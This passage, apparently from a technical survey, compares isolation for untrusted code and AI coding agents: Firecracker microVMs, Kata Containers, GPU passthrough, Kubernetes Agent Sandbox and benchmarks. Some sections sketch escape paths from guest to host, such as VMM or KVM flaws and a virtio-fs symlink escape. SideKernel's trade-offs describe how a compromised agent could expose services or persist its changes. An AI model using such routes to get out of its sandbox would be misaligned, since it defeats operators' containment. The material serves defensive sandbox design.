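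QEMU, the usual VMM for KVM, was too large and slow for Lambda. It had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could emulate over 40 devices. AWS based Firecracker on crosvm, Google's VMM for Chrome OS, and deleted what Lambda did not need, including the USB and graphics drivers. By 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

That version emulated a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Emulating the disk took about 1,400 lines of code, and the keyboard controller took fewer than 50. Later versions also have a vsock device. Firecracker has no BIOS, the firmware that normally starts a computer, so it loads a Linux kernel into the guest's memory and starts it directly. In 2020 it could not run Windows or move a running virtual machine to another server.

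Firecracker limits how many disk and network operations each guest can perform. These limits protect other customers, because every operation also uses processor time in the VMM and the host's kernel. AWS enforces them outside the guest, since a compromised guest kernel could ignore limits it was supposed to enforce itself.

Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, which operators can list or kill like any other Linux program. An attacker who takes over that process gets the resources of one microVM, such as its memory and disk file. The attacker still has to escape the process to reach another customer's microVM.

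### The jailer and the host kernel

A small program called the *jailer* makes this harder. Before the guest starts, the jailer puts the Firecracker process into its own namespaces, takes away its privileges and restricts it to a directory containing only the few files it needs. It also applies a seccomp filter. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 kinds of ioctl request, of which KVM required 22. By 2026 Firecracker had separate filters for different threads, so each thread could make only the calls its job required.

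These are the mechanisms of an ordinary container, but, like gVisor's filter, they always confine the same program and can therefore be much stricter.

An attacker with a process in the sandbox can use an ordinary Linux flaw to take over the guest kernel, and AWS's design assumes that this will happen. The attacker then needs a flaw in Firecracker's device code, followed by one in the host kernel that can be reached through the jailer's filter. A flaw in KVM would be worse because KVM is part of the host kernel and handles exits directly, so the attacker could go from level 2 to level 3 without going through Firecracker or the jailer.

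Firecracker depends on more of the host's kernel than KVM, which accounted for about 120,000 lines of code in 2020. Linux also schedules the virtual processors, manages memory, writes to disk, passes on network packets and enforces the jailer's restrictions. Agache and colleagues accept that using these components enlarges the trusted computing base, but they preferred them to new ones because the components had been in use for decades and AWS's staff already knew how to operate them.

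One study found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and a VMM reportedly uses mostly such code. This is a fair reason to expect fewer bugs, but every guest on the server can reach that code, and one serious bug there may be enough to break the isolation. The processor also has to keep guests apart. AWS disables simultaneous multithreading, which runs two threads on one processor core, to reduce leaks between guests.

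### The 2020 measurements

Agache and colleagues compared Firecracker 0.20 with QEMU 4.2 and Cloud Hypervisor, another small VMM written in Rust. They used a physical server with 48 processor cores, 384 GB of memory and four local solid-state disks. All three VMMs ran a Linux kernel with almost every driver removed.

For the start-up test, each microVM had one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory and no network. Timing ended when the guest kernel started its first program. In 500 consecutive starts, Cloud Hypervisor and a preconfigured Firecracker process took about half as long as QEMU. When 50 microVMs started at once, 99% of the preconfigured Firecracker machines were ready within 146 milliseconds, compared with 158 for Cloud Hypervisor. Including the time to launch and configure Firecracker removed much of its advantage over QEMU.

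The guest's contents affected start-up time as much as the VMM did. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. A network card added about 20 milliseconds. These delays help explain why Agache and colleagues give two start-up times, "less than 125ms" in their introduction and "as little as 150ms" for a production kernel and its programs.

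"Firecracker: Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications" also states that one host can create up to 150 microVMs a second, but it reports no separate test of this rate. The rate is plausible, because a server with 50 starts in progress, nearly all of them finishing within 146 milliseconds, would complete more than 300 a second. This calculation leaves out the time needed to configure each VMM.

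| Measurement in 2020 | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor | QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra memory per microVM | about 3 MB | about 13 MB | about 131 MB |
| Data received over one network connection | 15.6 Gb/s | 23.1 Gb/s | 23.8 Gb/s |

Low memory use matters because Lambda functions can be as small as 128 MB, and about 8,000 of them fit in a server with 1 TB of memory. At that density, QEMU would need roughly another terabyte for itself, while Firecracker would need 24 GB. These figures cover only the VMM's memory, and each guest kernel also uses some of the memory inside its microVM.

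Disk speed was Firecracker's weak point. The server's hardware could perform more than 340,000 small random reads a second, but a Firecracker guest reached about 13,000 because Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time, taking about 77 microseconds for each. A fast disk reaches full speed only when it can work on many requests at once. A single small read took just 49 microseconds longer than on the bare server.

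Writes looked much faster than they should have, because Firecracker did not carry out the guest's requests to flush data to the disk. A program could receive confirmation that its data was safe and still lose it in a power failure. Cloud Hypervisor had both faults at the time. Firecracker's developers planned to fix them, so the disk results are a poor guide to current versions.

### More recent figures

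The start-up and memory figures from 2020 are still quoted. Northflank, a hosting company, gives a start-up time of 125 milliseconds and memory use of 5 MiB for Firecracker, and a start-up time of less than 100 milliseconds for Cloud Hypervisor. Unikraft, which sells a competing product, claims that a standard Linux guest on Firecracker needs at least 330 milliseconds to start its first program. Both Firecracker start-up times may be accurate, because the choice of guest kernel greatly affected the 2020 results.

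An agent often needs a complete development environment, which takes longer to start. Fly.io sells Firecracker-based virtual machines called Sprites, where a coding agent can keep its files and installed programs between tasks. According to Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers*, the company's chief executive says a Sprite comes online in one to twelve seconds.

Oracle measured Firecracker's performance inside a rented virtual machine, the arrangement that Tencent's engineers avoided by choosing gVisor. It gave one microVM a single virtual processor and 5 GB of memory, and ran the same tests on a physical server. The physical server was 3.5% faster at calculation, 8–11% faster at moving data in memory and 16% faster at writing a file to disk. Oracle describes the results as illustrative. They suggest that the second layer of virtualization slows a single microVM only a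 little, but they don't show whether the same is true of hundreds on one server.

Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS launched in November 2026, show some drawbacks of strong isolation. They put each selected container, or small group of containers, into a Firecracker microVM. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that customers cannot give a sandbox direct access to a GPU or run more than five sandboxes per virtual processor. Customers also get half the computing power on servers with simultaneous multithreading, presumably because AWS leaves one of the two threads on each core idle.

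### Starting from a snapshot

A start-up time of 125 milliseconds was too slow for Lambda when a customer was waiting, so in 2020 AWS kept a few microVMs running in reserve. The number needed is the rate at which Lambda uses them multiplied by the time taken to create one. At eight new microVMs a second and 0.125 seconds each, AWS needs one spare. The reserve removes the wait for the kernel to start, but each customer's application still has to load.

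A *snapshot* avoids both delays. The operator starts a microVM, lets the application finish loading, pauses the machine and saves it to disk. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a snapshot contains the memory of all running processes, the disk, and open files and network connections. Firecracker can later restore this state in a new microVM, and the application continues from where it stopped. Memory pages can load when the guest first uses them, so the machine does not have to wait for the whole memory file to load.

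An older edition of Firecracker's documentation lists a target of under 8 milliseconds to resume a microVM with 512 MB of memory on an Intel processor, and under 3 on an Arm processor. The application may run slowly at first while its memory loads. Network connections may have broken in the meantime, and according to the same documentation, vsock connections do not fully survive.

Developers who use Lambda MicroVMs supply a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building a container image. AWS runs the Dockerfile, starts the application and takes a snapshot. It then launches a new microVM from that snapshot for each session. AWS can suspend an idle microVM and resume it when work arrives.

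### Why clones can share secrets

Operators often start many microVMs from one snapshot, so each begins as an exact copy of the others. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains why this is dangerous for programs that rely on unique values. If an application creates a password or identification number before the snapshot, every copy has the same one. An attacker who compromises one agent's microVM could read a secret that also works in the others.

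Clones can also generate identical values after the restore. Computers produce most random numbers with a formula that turns a secret internal state into a number and a new state. Two clones with the same state will produce the same sequence until they mix in fresh randomness. Before then, they may generate the same encryption key or reuse a number that an encryption method requires to be different every time.

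*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposes two remedies. One lets a program mark memory that the system must erase when it suspends the machine, which keeps secrets out of the snapshot. The other, VMGenID, notifies the guest that it has become a new copy. Firecracker implements VMGenID by writing a new 16-byte random value into the guest's memory after each restore and alerting the guest kernel. Linux mixes this value into its random number generator. It has supported this since version 5.18 on machines that describe their hardware through ACPI, as most Intel servers do, and since version 6.10 on those that use DeviceTree, which is common on Arm.

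VMGenID fixes only the kernel's random number generator. Libraries such as OpenSSL keep their own random state, and AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) points out that they have no routine for detecting the kernel's notification. AWS now supplies a modified version of OpenSSL for Lambda MicroVMs. It also tells developers to create secrets only after a microVM starts and to take random numbers from the kernel. An operator can follow this advice in its own software, but an agent may install libraries that don't. The safest course is to take the snapshot before the agent or its credentials enter the microVM.

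### Other VMMs

Cloud Hypervisor shares code with Firecracker but supports more features, including Windows guests, direct access to GPUs and moving a running virtual machine between servers. Kata Containers can use either as its VMM. libkrun lets container tools start each container in a microVM, and Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* shows how to use it through Podman, an alternative to Docker. Hyperlight, which Microsoft created, runs individual functions in virtual machines that have no operating system kernel.

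### SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents on a Mac

Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, so it cannot run directly on macOS. Prasakis wrote SideKernel for developers who want to run Claude Code in a microVM on their own Mac. Its VMM uses Apple's Virtualization framework instead of KVM. The guest runs a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers with a standard set of Ubuntu programs. SideKernel checks both against fixed cryptographic fingerprints.

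Running `sidekernel` in a terminal on a Mac starts a temporary microVM and shares the current folder with it. A small helper in the guest mounts the folder, opens a terminal and communicates with the Mac through vsock. A separate program on the Mac adds the developer's Claude credentials to outgoing requests, so they do not have to be stored in the microVM.

Prasakis made several choices that favour convenience over strict isolation:

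- The agent can read, change or delete anything in the shared folder. Sharing it also exposes file-handling code on the Mac, which Firecracker avoids by offering only a virtual disk.
- If a program in the microVM opens a network port, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac automatically. Prasakis accepts that a hostile agent could use this to expose a malicious service.
- Internet access is open until someone turns on a switch that blocks everything except Anthropic's servers. Turning the switch off again requires the user's approval.
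- A command in the microVM saves installed programs and settings for later sessions. A compromised agent could presumably use it to preserve its own changes, even though each microVM is temporary.

These choices came from the survey described earlier. Of the 42 coding-agent users who were not running a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it and 11 knew of no good option. The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about networking, repeated set-up and sharing files.

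A third of the coding-agent users in the survey worked in security, and Prasakis expects sandboxes to be less common among developers in general. However, 7 of the people who had never used a sandbox considered their agent's built-in protection sufficient. Some of them may have been using the sandboxes in Codex or Claude Code, so the survey may understate how many people have some confinement.

Prasakis then tested SideKernel against four other microVM products for the Mac. In each of 23 tests, he checked whether a product had a built-in way to do a task, such as pasting an image into Claude Code or keeping installed packages after a restart.

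| Area | Tests | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing files and the clipboard | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Networking | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Setting up the environment | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 19 | 19 | 12 |

Although SideKernel tied with Docker Sandboxes, it lacked two of that product's security features, which let users allow selected internet addresses and see which sites an agent has contacted. Prasakis also designed the tests, ran them himself and weighted them equally. They measure convenience, and none includes an attempt to break out of a microVM.

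SideKernel has had no formal security review, and Prasakis tested it only on Macs with M1 and M4 chips. Its Linux guest is unsuitable for testing native Mac apps, which a Seatbelt sandbox can run. For other projects, the microVM should protect the rest of the Mac better than running the agent directly, but it cannot protect the project itself. Any code the agent leaves in the shared folder will run outside the microVM if the developer later builds or tests the project on the Mac.

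## Kata Containers, virtual machines run as containers

A VMM such as Firecracker creates a virtual machine, but another program has to put a container image into it, start the right command and collect the output. Kata Containers, a container runtime like `runc` or gVisor's `runsc`, does this work. For each request, it starts a VMM, boots a small Linux guest and runs the container inside. Kata Containers comes with a guest kernel and several VMMs. Its own software is mainly one program on the host and another in the guest.

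Operators typically use Kata through Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers. Kubernetes groups containers into *pods*, and the containers in a pod run on the same server and share a network address. Kata gives each pod one virtual machine, and the guest kernel separates the pod's containers with ordinary namespaces and cgroups. An attacker who takes over that kernel therefore controls every container in the pod. If an operator puts an agent's tools in one container and a program holding the agent's passwords in another container in the same pod, only the guest kernel separates them.

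### From a pod request to a running process

To run an agent's tools under Kata, an operator adds the line `runtimeClassName: kata-qemu` to the pod's description. A RuntimeClass is a Kubernetes object that links that name to a runtime installed on the servers, so one cluster can offer `runc`, gVisor and Kata side by side. Kubernetes chooses a server and sends the request to containerd, the program that manages containers there. No guest exists yet to send back anything hostile, so the main risk at this stage is that someone leaves the line out. Kubernetes then uses the default runtime, usually `runc`, and the pod shares the host's kernel without any warning.

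Next, containerd starts Kata's *shim*, a host program that stands in for the container. Containerd needs a process that it can start, stop and read output from, and the shim provides this for a process inside a virtual machine. According to Kata Containers, one shim now serves a whole pod, whereas a pod with N containers used to need 2N+1 shims. The shim runs on the host for as long as the pod does and has to read whatever the guest reports.

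The shim starts the VMM, which loads a minimal guest kernel and a disk image. A hostile guest can then trigger VM exits, put malformed requests in the virtio queues described earlier, and send any network packet, including one with a false sender address. According to Kata Containers' *threat model*, the guest's virtual network card usually connects to a TAP device, a software network port in the host's kernel. The host must process those packets, although the guest cannot make socket calls to the host as a process in an ordinary container can.

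Once the guest has booted, it starts a program called the kata-agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. The shim sends it commands over vsock, using a compact protocol called ttRPC. According to Red Hat, the kata-agent manages the containers and the processes inside them. It sets up a container's namespaces much as `runc` would on the host, then starts the requested command. Output from that command, and from any command run in the container later, returns through the same vsock device.

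An attacker who controls the guest kernel also controls the kata-agent, and can send malformed replies, flood the shim with output or falsely report that a process has stopped. The host therefore can't rely on the kata-agent to enforce a limit or end a process, but it can kill the VMM, which ends the whole virtual machine. The host's kernel may be exposed too. Chromium's *virtio-vsock* describes a common arrangement called vhost, in which the host kernel moves the data and the VMM handles only control information. A serious flaw in that kernel code could let an attacker move from level 2 to level 3 without any flaw in the VMM.

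Kata can supply the container's files in two ways. If the host stores container images as block devices, Kata uses a block device, which is a virtual disk of the kind described earlier. Otherwise, it uses virtio-fs, which lets the guest see a directory on the host and send requests to open, create, rename or link files.

Virtio-fs is more convenient than a block device because the host can update a shared file, such as a password or a configuration setting, while the pod is running. But it also gives a hostile guest more ways to attack the host, which has to interpret names and links that the guest chose. A mistake can give the guest access to files outside the shared directory. CraftedSignal's *Kata Containers Guest-to-Host Root Escape via Virtiofs FUSE_SYMLINK* (2026) reports a flaw of this kind that let an administrator in the guest become an administrator on the host. A block device avoids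 this risk, which is why Firecracker offers only virtual disks.

### How the choice of VMM changes the boundary

The Kata Containers documentation compares the four main VMMs. The project built one of them, Dragonball, into the Rust version of its runtime. The ratings in the last three rows are the project's own.

| | QEMU | Cloud Hypervisor | Dragonball | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | C | Rust | Rust | Rust |
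| Shared directories | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding memory or processors to a running guest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct access to a physical device | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start-up speed | Good | Excellent | Best | Excellent |
| Resource overhead | Medium | Low | Lowest | Lowest |
| Isolation | Good | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent |

Because Firecracker lacks some features, a Kubernetes operator has to fix the size of the virtual machine before it starts, and Kata lists only partial support for the interface that Kubernetes uses to control container runtimes. In return, the host runs less code on the guest's behalf. According to an old edition of the Kata Containers documentation, Cloud Hypervisor was more compatible than Firecracker but exposed more devices to the guest.

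The Kata project recommends Dragonball for most users. Dragonball runs in the same process as Kata's runtime, which saves memory and avoids the delay of passing messages between two processes. Sharing a process also means that a guest that exploited a flaw in Dragonball's device code would gain control of the process that manages the pod, whereas Firecracker can run in a separate process confined by its jailer. Kata rates the isolation of both as excellent, but Firecracker's seems stronger unless the operator confines the combined process equally tightly.

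QEMU is the oldest and largest of the four, and it supports the widest range of processors. Red Hat uses it for Kata on OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes. An operator can use more than one VMM, since each can have its own RuntimeClass.

### Passing a GPU to the guest

Many operators need one of the more capable VMMs because they use GPUs. Emulating a GPU in software would be far too slow for AI work, so Kata gives the guest the physical card, which is called *device passthrough*. The host's usual driver releases the card, and a part of Linux called VFIO lets the VMM assign it to the virtual machine. The guest then runs NVIDIA's driver in its own kernel and sends commands to the card directly.

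Passthrough contains driver flaws better than gVisor does, because gVisor relies on the driver in the host's kernel. With passthrough, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the driver would gain control of only the guest kernel.

The card creates a new risk, because GPUs use *direct memory access* (DMA). A driver gives the card a memory address, and the card reads or writes there without involving the processor. The second-level page table that confines a guest kernel applies only to the processor's memory accesses. With no other protection, a compromised guest could give the card an address in the host kernel's memory and have the card overwrite the data there.

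Servers prevent this with an *input–output memory management unit* (IOMMU), hardware that checks and translates the addresses devices use. The host kernel keeps a table for the card that contains only the virtual machine's memory, and the guest cannot change it. A write to memory then works like this:

1. The guest's driver tells the card to write its result to page 10 of the guest's memory.
2. The card sends out the write, labelled with the card's hardware identity.
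3. The IOMMU finds the table for that card. It might show that the guest's page 10 is page 500,000 of the server's memory, and the write goes there.
4. If the guest gives a page that is not in the table, the IOMMU blocks the write and reports an error to the host.

Devices also use memory writes to send interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its work and handle an event. The IOMMU can check these writes too, so that a hostile guest can't use its card to imitate another device.

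The IOMMU and its configuration therefore become part of the trusted computing base. Some devices can exchange data with each other without passing through the IOMMU, so Linux requires an operator to assign such a group of devices together. The IOMMU does not protect the card's own memory or firmware. If a compromised guest leaves data or altered firmware behind, the next guest depends on the operator to reset the card properly.

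Passthrough also makes memory harder to share. The card may access any page of the guest's memory at any time, so the host normally has to reserve all of that memory and keep it in place. The operator then loses much of the saving from allocating a microVM's memory only when the microVM uses it.

Kata does not support passthrough with Firecracker, so an operator who needs a GPU must choose QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor or Dragonball. Agents that don't need a GPU in the sandbox can still run on Firecracker, the smaller VMM.

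### What Kata costs

Kata's documentation ranks the VMMs but gives no times or memory figures. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) presents Edera, a competing system that also runs containers in virtual machines. It reports the total time to start a container, including the time to start the virtual machine where there was one.

| System | Time to start a container |
|---|---|
| Docker with `runc` | 0.57 seconds |
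| gVisor | 0.68 seconds |
| Edera, faster mode | 1.1 seconds |
| Kata with Dragonball | 1.9 seconds |
| Firecracker | 2.4 seconds |

Kata took about 1.3 seconds longer to start than Docker. Firecracker's time is much longer than the one AWS reported because this test waited for the whole container, not just the guest kernel. Kata did better in the paper's memory tests, where it performed about as well as Docker. One competitor's test from January 2025 is weak evidence for current versions, so an operator who cares about a few hundred milliseconds would have to measure again.

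*Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a study of confidential computing on Arm processors, tested web serving. Kata handled fewer requests than `runc` and the study's own system, Fasco, at almost every file size. However, `runc` was also slower than Docker, even though Docker normally uses `runc` to start containers. The set-ups must have differed in more than the runtime, so the result is weak evidence of how Kata performs on an ordinary server.

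An extra second or two at startup hardly matters in an hour-long coding session, but it matters much more if an agent needs a new sandbox for every short script or if a user is waiting for the agent to start.

### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes works best with services made up of many interchangeable copies, but an agent usually needs one workspace that keeps its name and files between requests. Agent Sandbox, a project within Kubernetes, provides this through a new kind of object called a `Sandbox`, which manages a single pod with a fixed network name and optional storage that survives restarts. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* lists the current release as 1.0.2, although the programming interface is still labelled beta.

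Three more objects shorten the wait for a sandbox. An administrator writes a `SandboxTemplate`, which specifies the image, runtime and network rules. A `SandboxWarmPool` uses the template to start sandboxes in advance. When an agent needs one, its software creates a `SandboxClaim` and receives a waiting sandbox from the pool, which then starts a replacement.

Starting a new pod adds about a second even without unusual delays, according to Kubernetes (2026). Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that Google's hosted version can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, with 90% of allocations completed within 200 milliseconds. These are the vendor's figures for allocating sandboxes that are already running. A pool of running sandboxes hides Kata's start-up time in the same way, but each waiting sandbox uses memory for its own guest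 kernel and VMM, and a sudden rush of claims can empty the pool.

Agent Sandbox relies on gVisor, Kata or another runtime to confine code. The operator selects the runtime with the same `runtimeClassName` line as before. The first example in the project's *Overview* omits this line, so on a cluster with the usual default, anyone who copies the example gets a Sandbox that runs as an ordinary container.

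Other protections depend on how the operator creates the sandbox. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, sandboxes made from a template do not receive the token that Kubernetes normally gives a pod for contacting its control system. By default, the template also blocks connections to internal addresses and accepts incoming traffic only from the project's own router. A `Sandbox` that an operator creates directly has neither the token restriction nor these network rules by default. Even with a template, the workload can connect to the public internet unless the operator adds stricter rules.

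Warm pools bring some complications of their own:

- An environment variable, a common way to pass a program its settings or passwords, has to be in place before the pod starts. A claim that sets one can't use a waiting sandbox. Templates refuse such claims by default.
- If an administrator changes a template to fix a vulnerable image, the waiting sandboxes keep the old image by default. The `Recreate` setting replaces them at once, but no setting replaces a sandbox that an agent has already claimed.
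- Suspending a sandbox shuts down its pod and keeps its stored files. Resuming it starts a new pod with those files, so a malicious program saved there can survive even though the guest kernel is new.

Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox can carry hostile content from one user to the next. Agent Sandbox allows a fresh sandbox per session, but a sandbox has no expiry time unless the operator sets one.

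Google has also started Agent Substrate, a separate project for much larger numbers of agents that are idle most of the time. It moves agents on and off running servers without going through all of Kubernetes' usual steps. Bradstock (2026) announced in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* that the project reached version 1.0 in November 2026.

Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* recommends Kata for highly untrusted code and for servers shared by several customers, and suggests gVisor where hardware virtualization is unavailable. Kata needs either a physical server or nested virtualization, a requirement that led Tencent to choose gVisor. Where that requirement is easy to meet, Kata also avoids gVisor's compatibility gaps. But the advice assumes a carefully chosen configuration, because a Kata pod that uses QEMU, virtio-fs and a passed-through GPU exposes far more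 to its guest than one that uses Firecracker and a virtual disk, and both appear in Kubernetes as Kata.

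## Speed, memory and exposed host code compared

Most published figures for these sandboxes come from the sandboxes' developers, who use different servers and stop timing at different points. A fair comparison has to run the designs on the same machine.

*Goldilocks Isolation* compared Docker (with `runc`), gVisor, Kata and Firecracker in January 2025. Edera's developers ran the tests on a physical server with eight Intel Xeon cores at 3.2 GHz and 16 GB of memory. Most tests gave each sandbox four virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, and the results are averages of five runs. gVisor used systrap, Kata used Dragonball, and Firecracker ran through firecracker-containerd, an adapter that lets containerd start microVMs.

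### Starting a sandbox and loading its software

The start-up times given earlier from that test (under a second for Docker and gVisor, about two seconds for Kata and Firecracker) don't include downloading the container image, which was already on the server. For agents, the image often has to be downloaded first.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured startup time when the server does not already have the container image. Downloading an image with three large Python packages over a 1 Gbit/s connection, starting a container and importing the packages took 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages took 15.0 of those seconds. Using Kata instead of Docker would have added roughly 1.3 seconds, so the operator would save far more time by keeping the image on the server than by choosing Docker over Kata.

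Importing any one of the three packages from the local disk took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds, or between 1.00 and 2.80 if Python had compiled the code in advance. Restoring a container from a snapshot taken after the import took 0.29–0.42 seconds. Restore time grows with snapshot size, at about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 milliseconds per megabyte, so a snapshot with 500 MB of packages would take almost two seconds. Operators also can't always predict which packages to include. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

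### Calculation, system calls and whole programs

Once a sandbox is running, the cost depends on the kind of work. The table shows two of the tests from *Goldilocks Isolation*.

| Test | Docker with `runc` | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for prime numbers, rounds per second | 367.8 | 366.9 | 366.7 | 183.8 |
| Building the Linux kernel, time relative to Docker | 1 | 1.7–2.6 | 1.6–2.2 | did not run |

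The build times are ranges because the paper gives only percentages by which Edera was "faster", and these could refer to either time or speed.

Pure calculation ran as fast in gVisor and Kata as in Docker. Firecracker scored lower, probably because the adapter made poor use of the four virtual processors. An older test with one virtual processor, described below, found no such gap.

The paper measured three system calls, including `fork`, which creates a process. Kata and Firecracker were faster than Docker at `fork`, and gVisor was the slowest. Calls in Kata and Firecracker stay inside the virtual machine, and they may also have skipped checks that Docker's seccomp filter adds.

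Despite its fast system calls, Kata was nearly as slow as gVisor in the kernel build. A build opens thousands of small files, and getting them into the virtual machine may have been the bottleneck. Memory may also have been a problem, because the test gave each sandbox all 16 GB of the server's memory, which causes more trouble for a virtual machine than for a container. One build on one server is not enough to conclude that Kata compiles slowly, but it does show that a program can run slowly even when `fork` is fast.

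The designs differed more in web serving. Docker reportedly handled 10,000 requests to a simple web server in 15 milliseconds and gVisor in 220, and Kata was close to Docker. The units must be wrong, since 15 milliseconds would mean more than 600,000 requests a second. If the same error affects both figures, gVisor took about 15 times as long as Docker.

### Network, disk and memory in 2020

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) compared ordinary containers, gVisor and Firecracker in more detail. The test server had a ten-core Intel Xeon processor, 64 GB of memory and a 10 Gb/s network card, and ran Linux 5.4.13. The speed results are now out of date because the tests used Firecracker 0.19.1 and a January 2020 release of gVisor on its KVM platform.

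A network round trip to another machine took 149 microseconds from a container, 319 from gVisor and 371 from Firecracker, whose packets passed through the network code of two kernels. Firecracker still matched the bare server's bandwidth, while gVisor reached only 0.8 Gb/s with netstack and 3.0 Gb/s with the host's network stack. Even so, gVisor's network speed on KVM had risen by nearly 800% since a release from March 2019.

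Disk reads were about equally fast in all three once the testers had emptied every cache. gVisor was slightly slower than a container at small writes. Firecracker's writes again looked too fast because of the missing flush described earlier.

gVisor was slowest at allocating memory, especially in small pieces, because the Sentry has to keep its own records as well as ask the host for memory. It reduces the number of requests by asking for 16 MB at a time, so a program that allocates 1 GB causes 64 host calls. In the 2025 tests, gVisor and Firecracker were both noticeably slower than the others at copying data in memory. Neither paper measured how much memory a sandbox of each kind uses, which operators need to know before they can plan a large fleet.

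### How much of the host's kernel each design runs

Anjali and colleagues also asked whether stronger isolation means less of the host's kernel runs. They used lcov, a tool that records which lines of a program's source code run and how often. They ran four simple workloads (calculating, sending data over the network, allocating memory and writing files) for ten minutes each, on each design and directly on the host.

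Linux runs a lot of code even on an idle server. To filter out this background activity, the researchers recorded an idle server for ten minutes and then counted only the lines that ran more often with the workload present. This removed 10,000–15,000 lines. The table combines the four workloads.

| Design | Host kernel lines run | Share of 806,318 lines | Host system calls allowed, of about 350 |
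|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | 63,163 | 7.83% | all |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.59% | 36 |
| Linux container | 90,595 | 11.23% | all but 44 |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.31% | 53 |

Programs ran more of the host's kernel code in all three sandboxes than they did with no isolation. gVisor ran slightly more of it than a container did, although gVisor has its own kernel.

This happened partly because isolation needs host code. Containers and gVisor sent their packets through a virtual network bridge and kept their files in a layered file system, and an unconfined program used neither. Firecracker and gVisor both used KVM. Much of the extra code was in additional branches of functions the host was already running, rather than in new parts of the kernel.

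The designs differed far more in how often they used the code. In the memory test, the container called one of the kernel's main memory-mapping functions more than a million times, gVisor 5,382 times and Firecracker 3,741 times. A function that checks whether a packet can be forwarded ran about 100 million times for the container, 1.8 million times for gVisor and never for Firecracker. gVisor's netstack did most of the network processing, but the host still had to inspect and route the finished packets.

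The totals would be different today because gVisor's current default, systrap, does not use KVM, and directfs has changed how gVisor opens files. The study also omitted Kata, whose result would depend heavily on the VMM and file-sharing method used.

### Why more code does not always mean more risk

In the study, lcov recorded the code that harmless programs happened to use, not the code an attacker could reach, so the table does not show that gVisor is less secure than a container. A compromised workload in a container can make any of the roughly 300 permitted system calls, including many that the tests never made. In Firecracker, an attacker who had taken over both the guest kernel and the VMM could still make only 36.

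The same line of kernel code can be exploitable from a container but harmless from gVisor, because the Sentry, rather than the untrusted program, chooses the arguments of gVisor's host calls.

Some lines of code are also more likely to contain bugs than others, since frequently used code tends to have fewer. A benign ten-minute test is unlikely to reach a rarely used error handler, but an attacker would look for one. lcov counted only code in the host's kernel, so the totals would not reflect a flaw in the gVisor Sentry or a VMM.

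Counting permitted system calls is also an imperfect way to measure exposed host code, because a single call such as `ioctl` can lead to an enormous amount of code. Anjali and colleagues argue that a narrower interface improves security only if it keeps the workload away from code likely to contain vulnerabilities. They describe their coverage results only as a hint about security, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a second kernel makes the host kernel irrelevant.

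### Slowing down the neighbours

A compromised workload can also harm other sandboxes without escaping, by overloading a resource they share. In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, Anjali and Swift (2025) looked for shared resources by tracing the host kernel's locks. A lock lets only one thread at a time change a piece of data, so sandboxes that take the same lock are using the same data and may have to wait for each other. Cgroups can divide memory and processor time between sandboxes, but they don't prevent this waiting.

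The researchers ran two copies of each program on a 20-core server with Linux 6.1, using `runc`, a November 2023 release of gVisor on KVM, and Firecracker 1.10.1. In the video-conversion test, the two copies shared an average of 15 locks in containers, 8 in gVisor and fewer than 4 in Firecracker. Most of the busiest locks protected the file system's journal, which records changes to the disk, or the lists of free memory. Copies in Firecracker usually shared the fewest locks, but in a small text-generation test they took their shared locks more often than copies in containers or gVisor did.

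Next, the researchers ran one workload alongside up to seven others that flooded the kernel with requests. Memory allocation slowed in containers and gVisor but stayed steady in Firecracker, which had already obtained its memory from the host. Creating and deleting files slowed in containers and stayed fairly steady in Firecracker, but the file test failed to run in gVisor.

In tests with more realistic programs, every design slowed under load when running image processing and machine learning, and none was consistently best. Two copies of larger server programs, however, slowed each other by less than 1%. Firecracker therefore protects well against some noisy neighbours, but an operator running hundreds of agents on one server can't assume that they will run without slowing each other.

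### Evidence from working agents

Maiti's report on nine healthcare agents is closer to real use than any of these benchmarks. Its upper estimate is that gVisor adds 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection, which would add half a second to a task in which an agent opened 100 connections.

Maiti's measurements are weak evidence. He gives approximate figures without stating the hardware, gVisor version, file sizes or number of runs, and he works for the company that used the agents. The deployment lasted 90 days, but the agents probably spent little of that time in gVisor. Maiti lists Kubernetes with gVisor as the target after three generations of virtual machine images, the last dated 9 March 2026, and the paper appeared that same month.

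It is better evidence that agents that mostly wait for a model can tolerate the delay, since their users would hardly notice the difference even if the connection figure were far off. The 20–40% estimate for sequential file reads deserves less confidence, because these agents rarely depended on fast file access.

### What slower system calls add to one task

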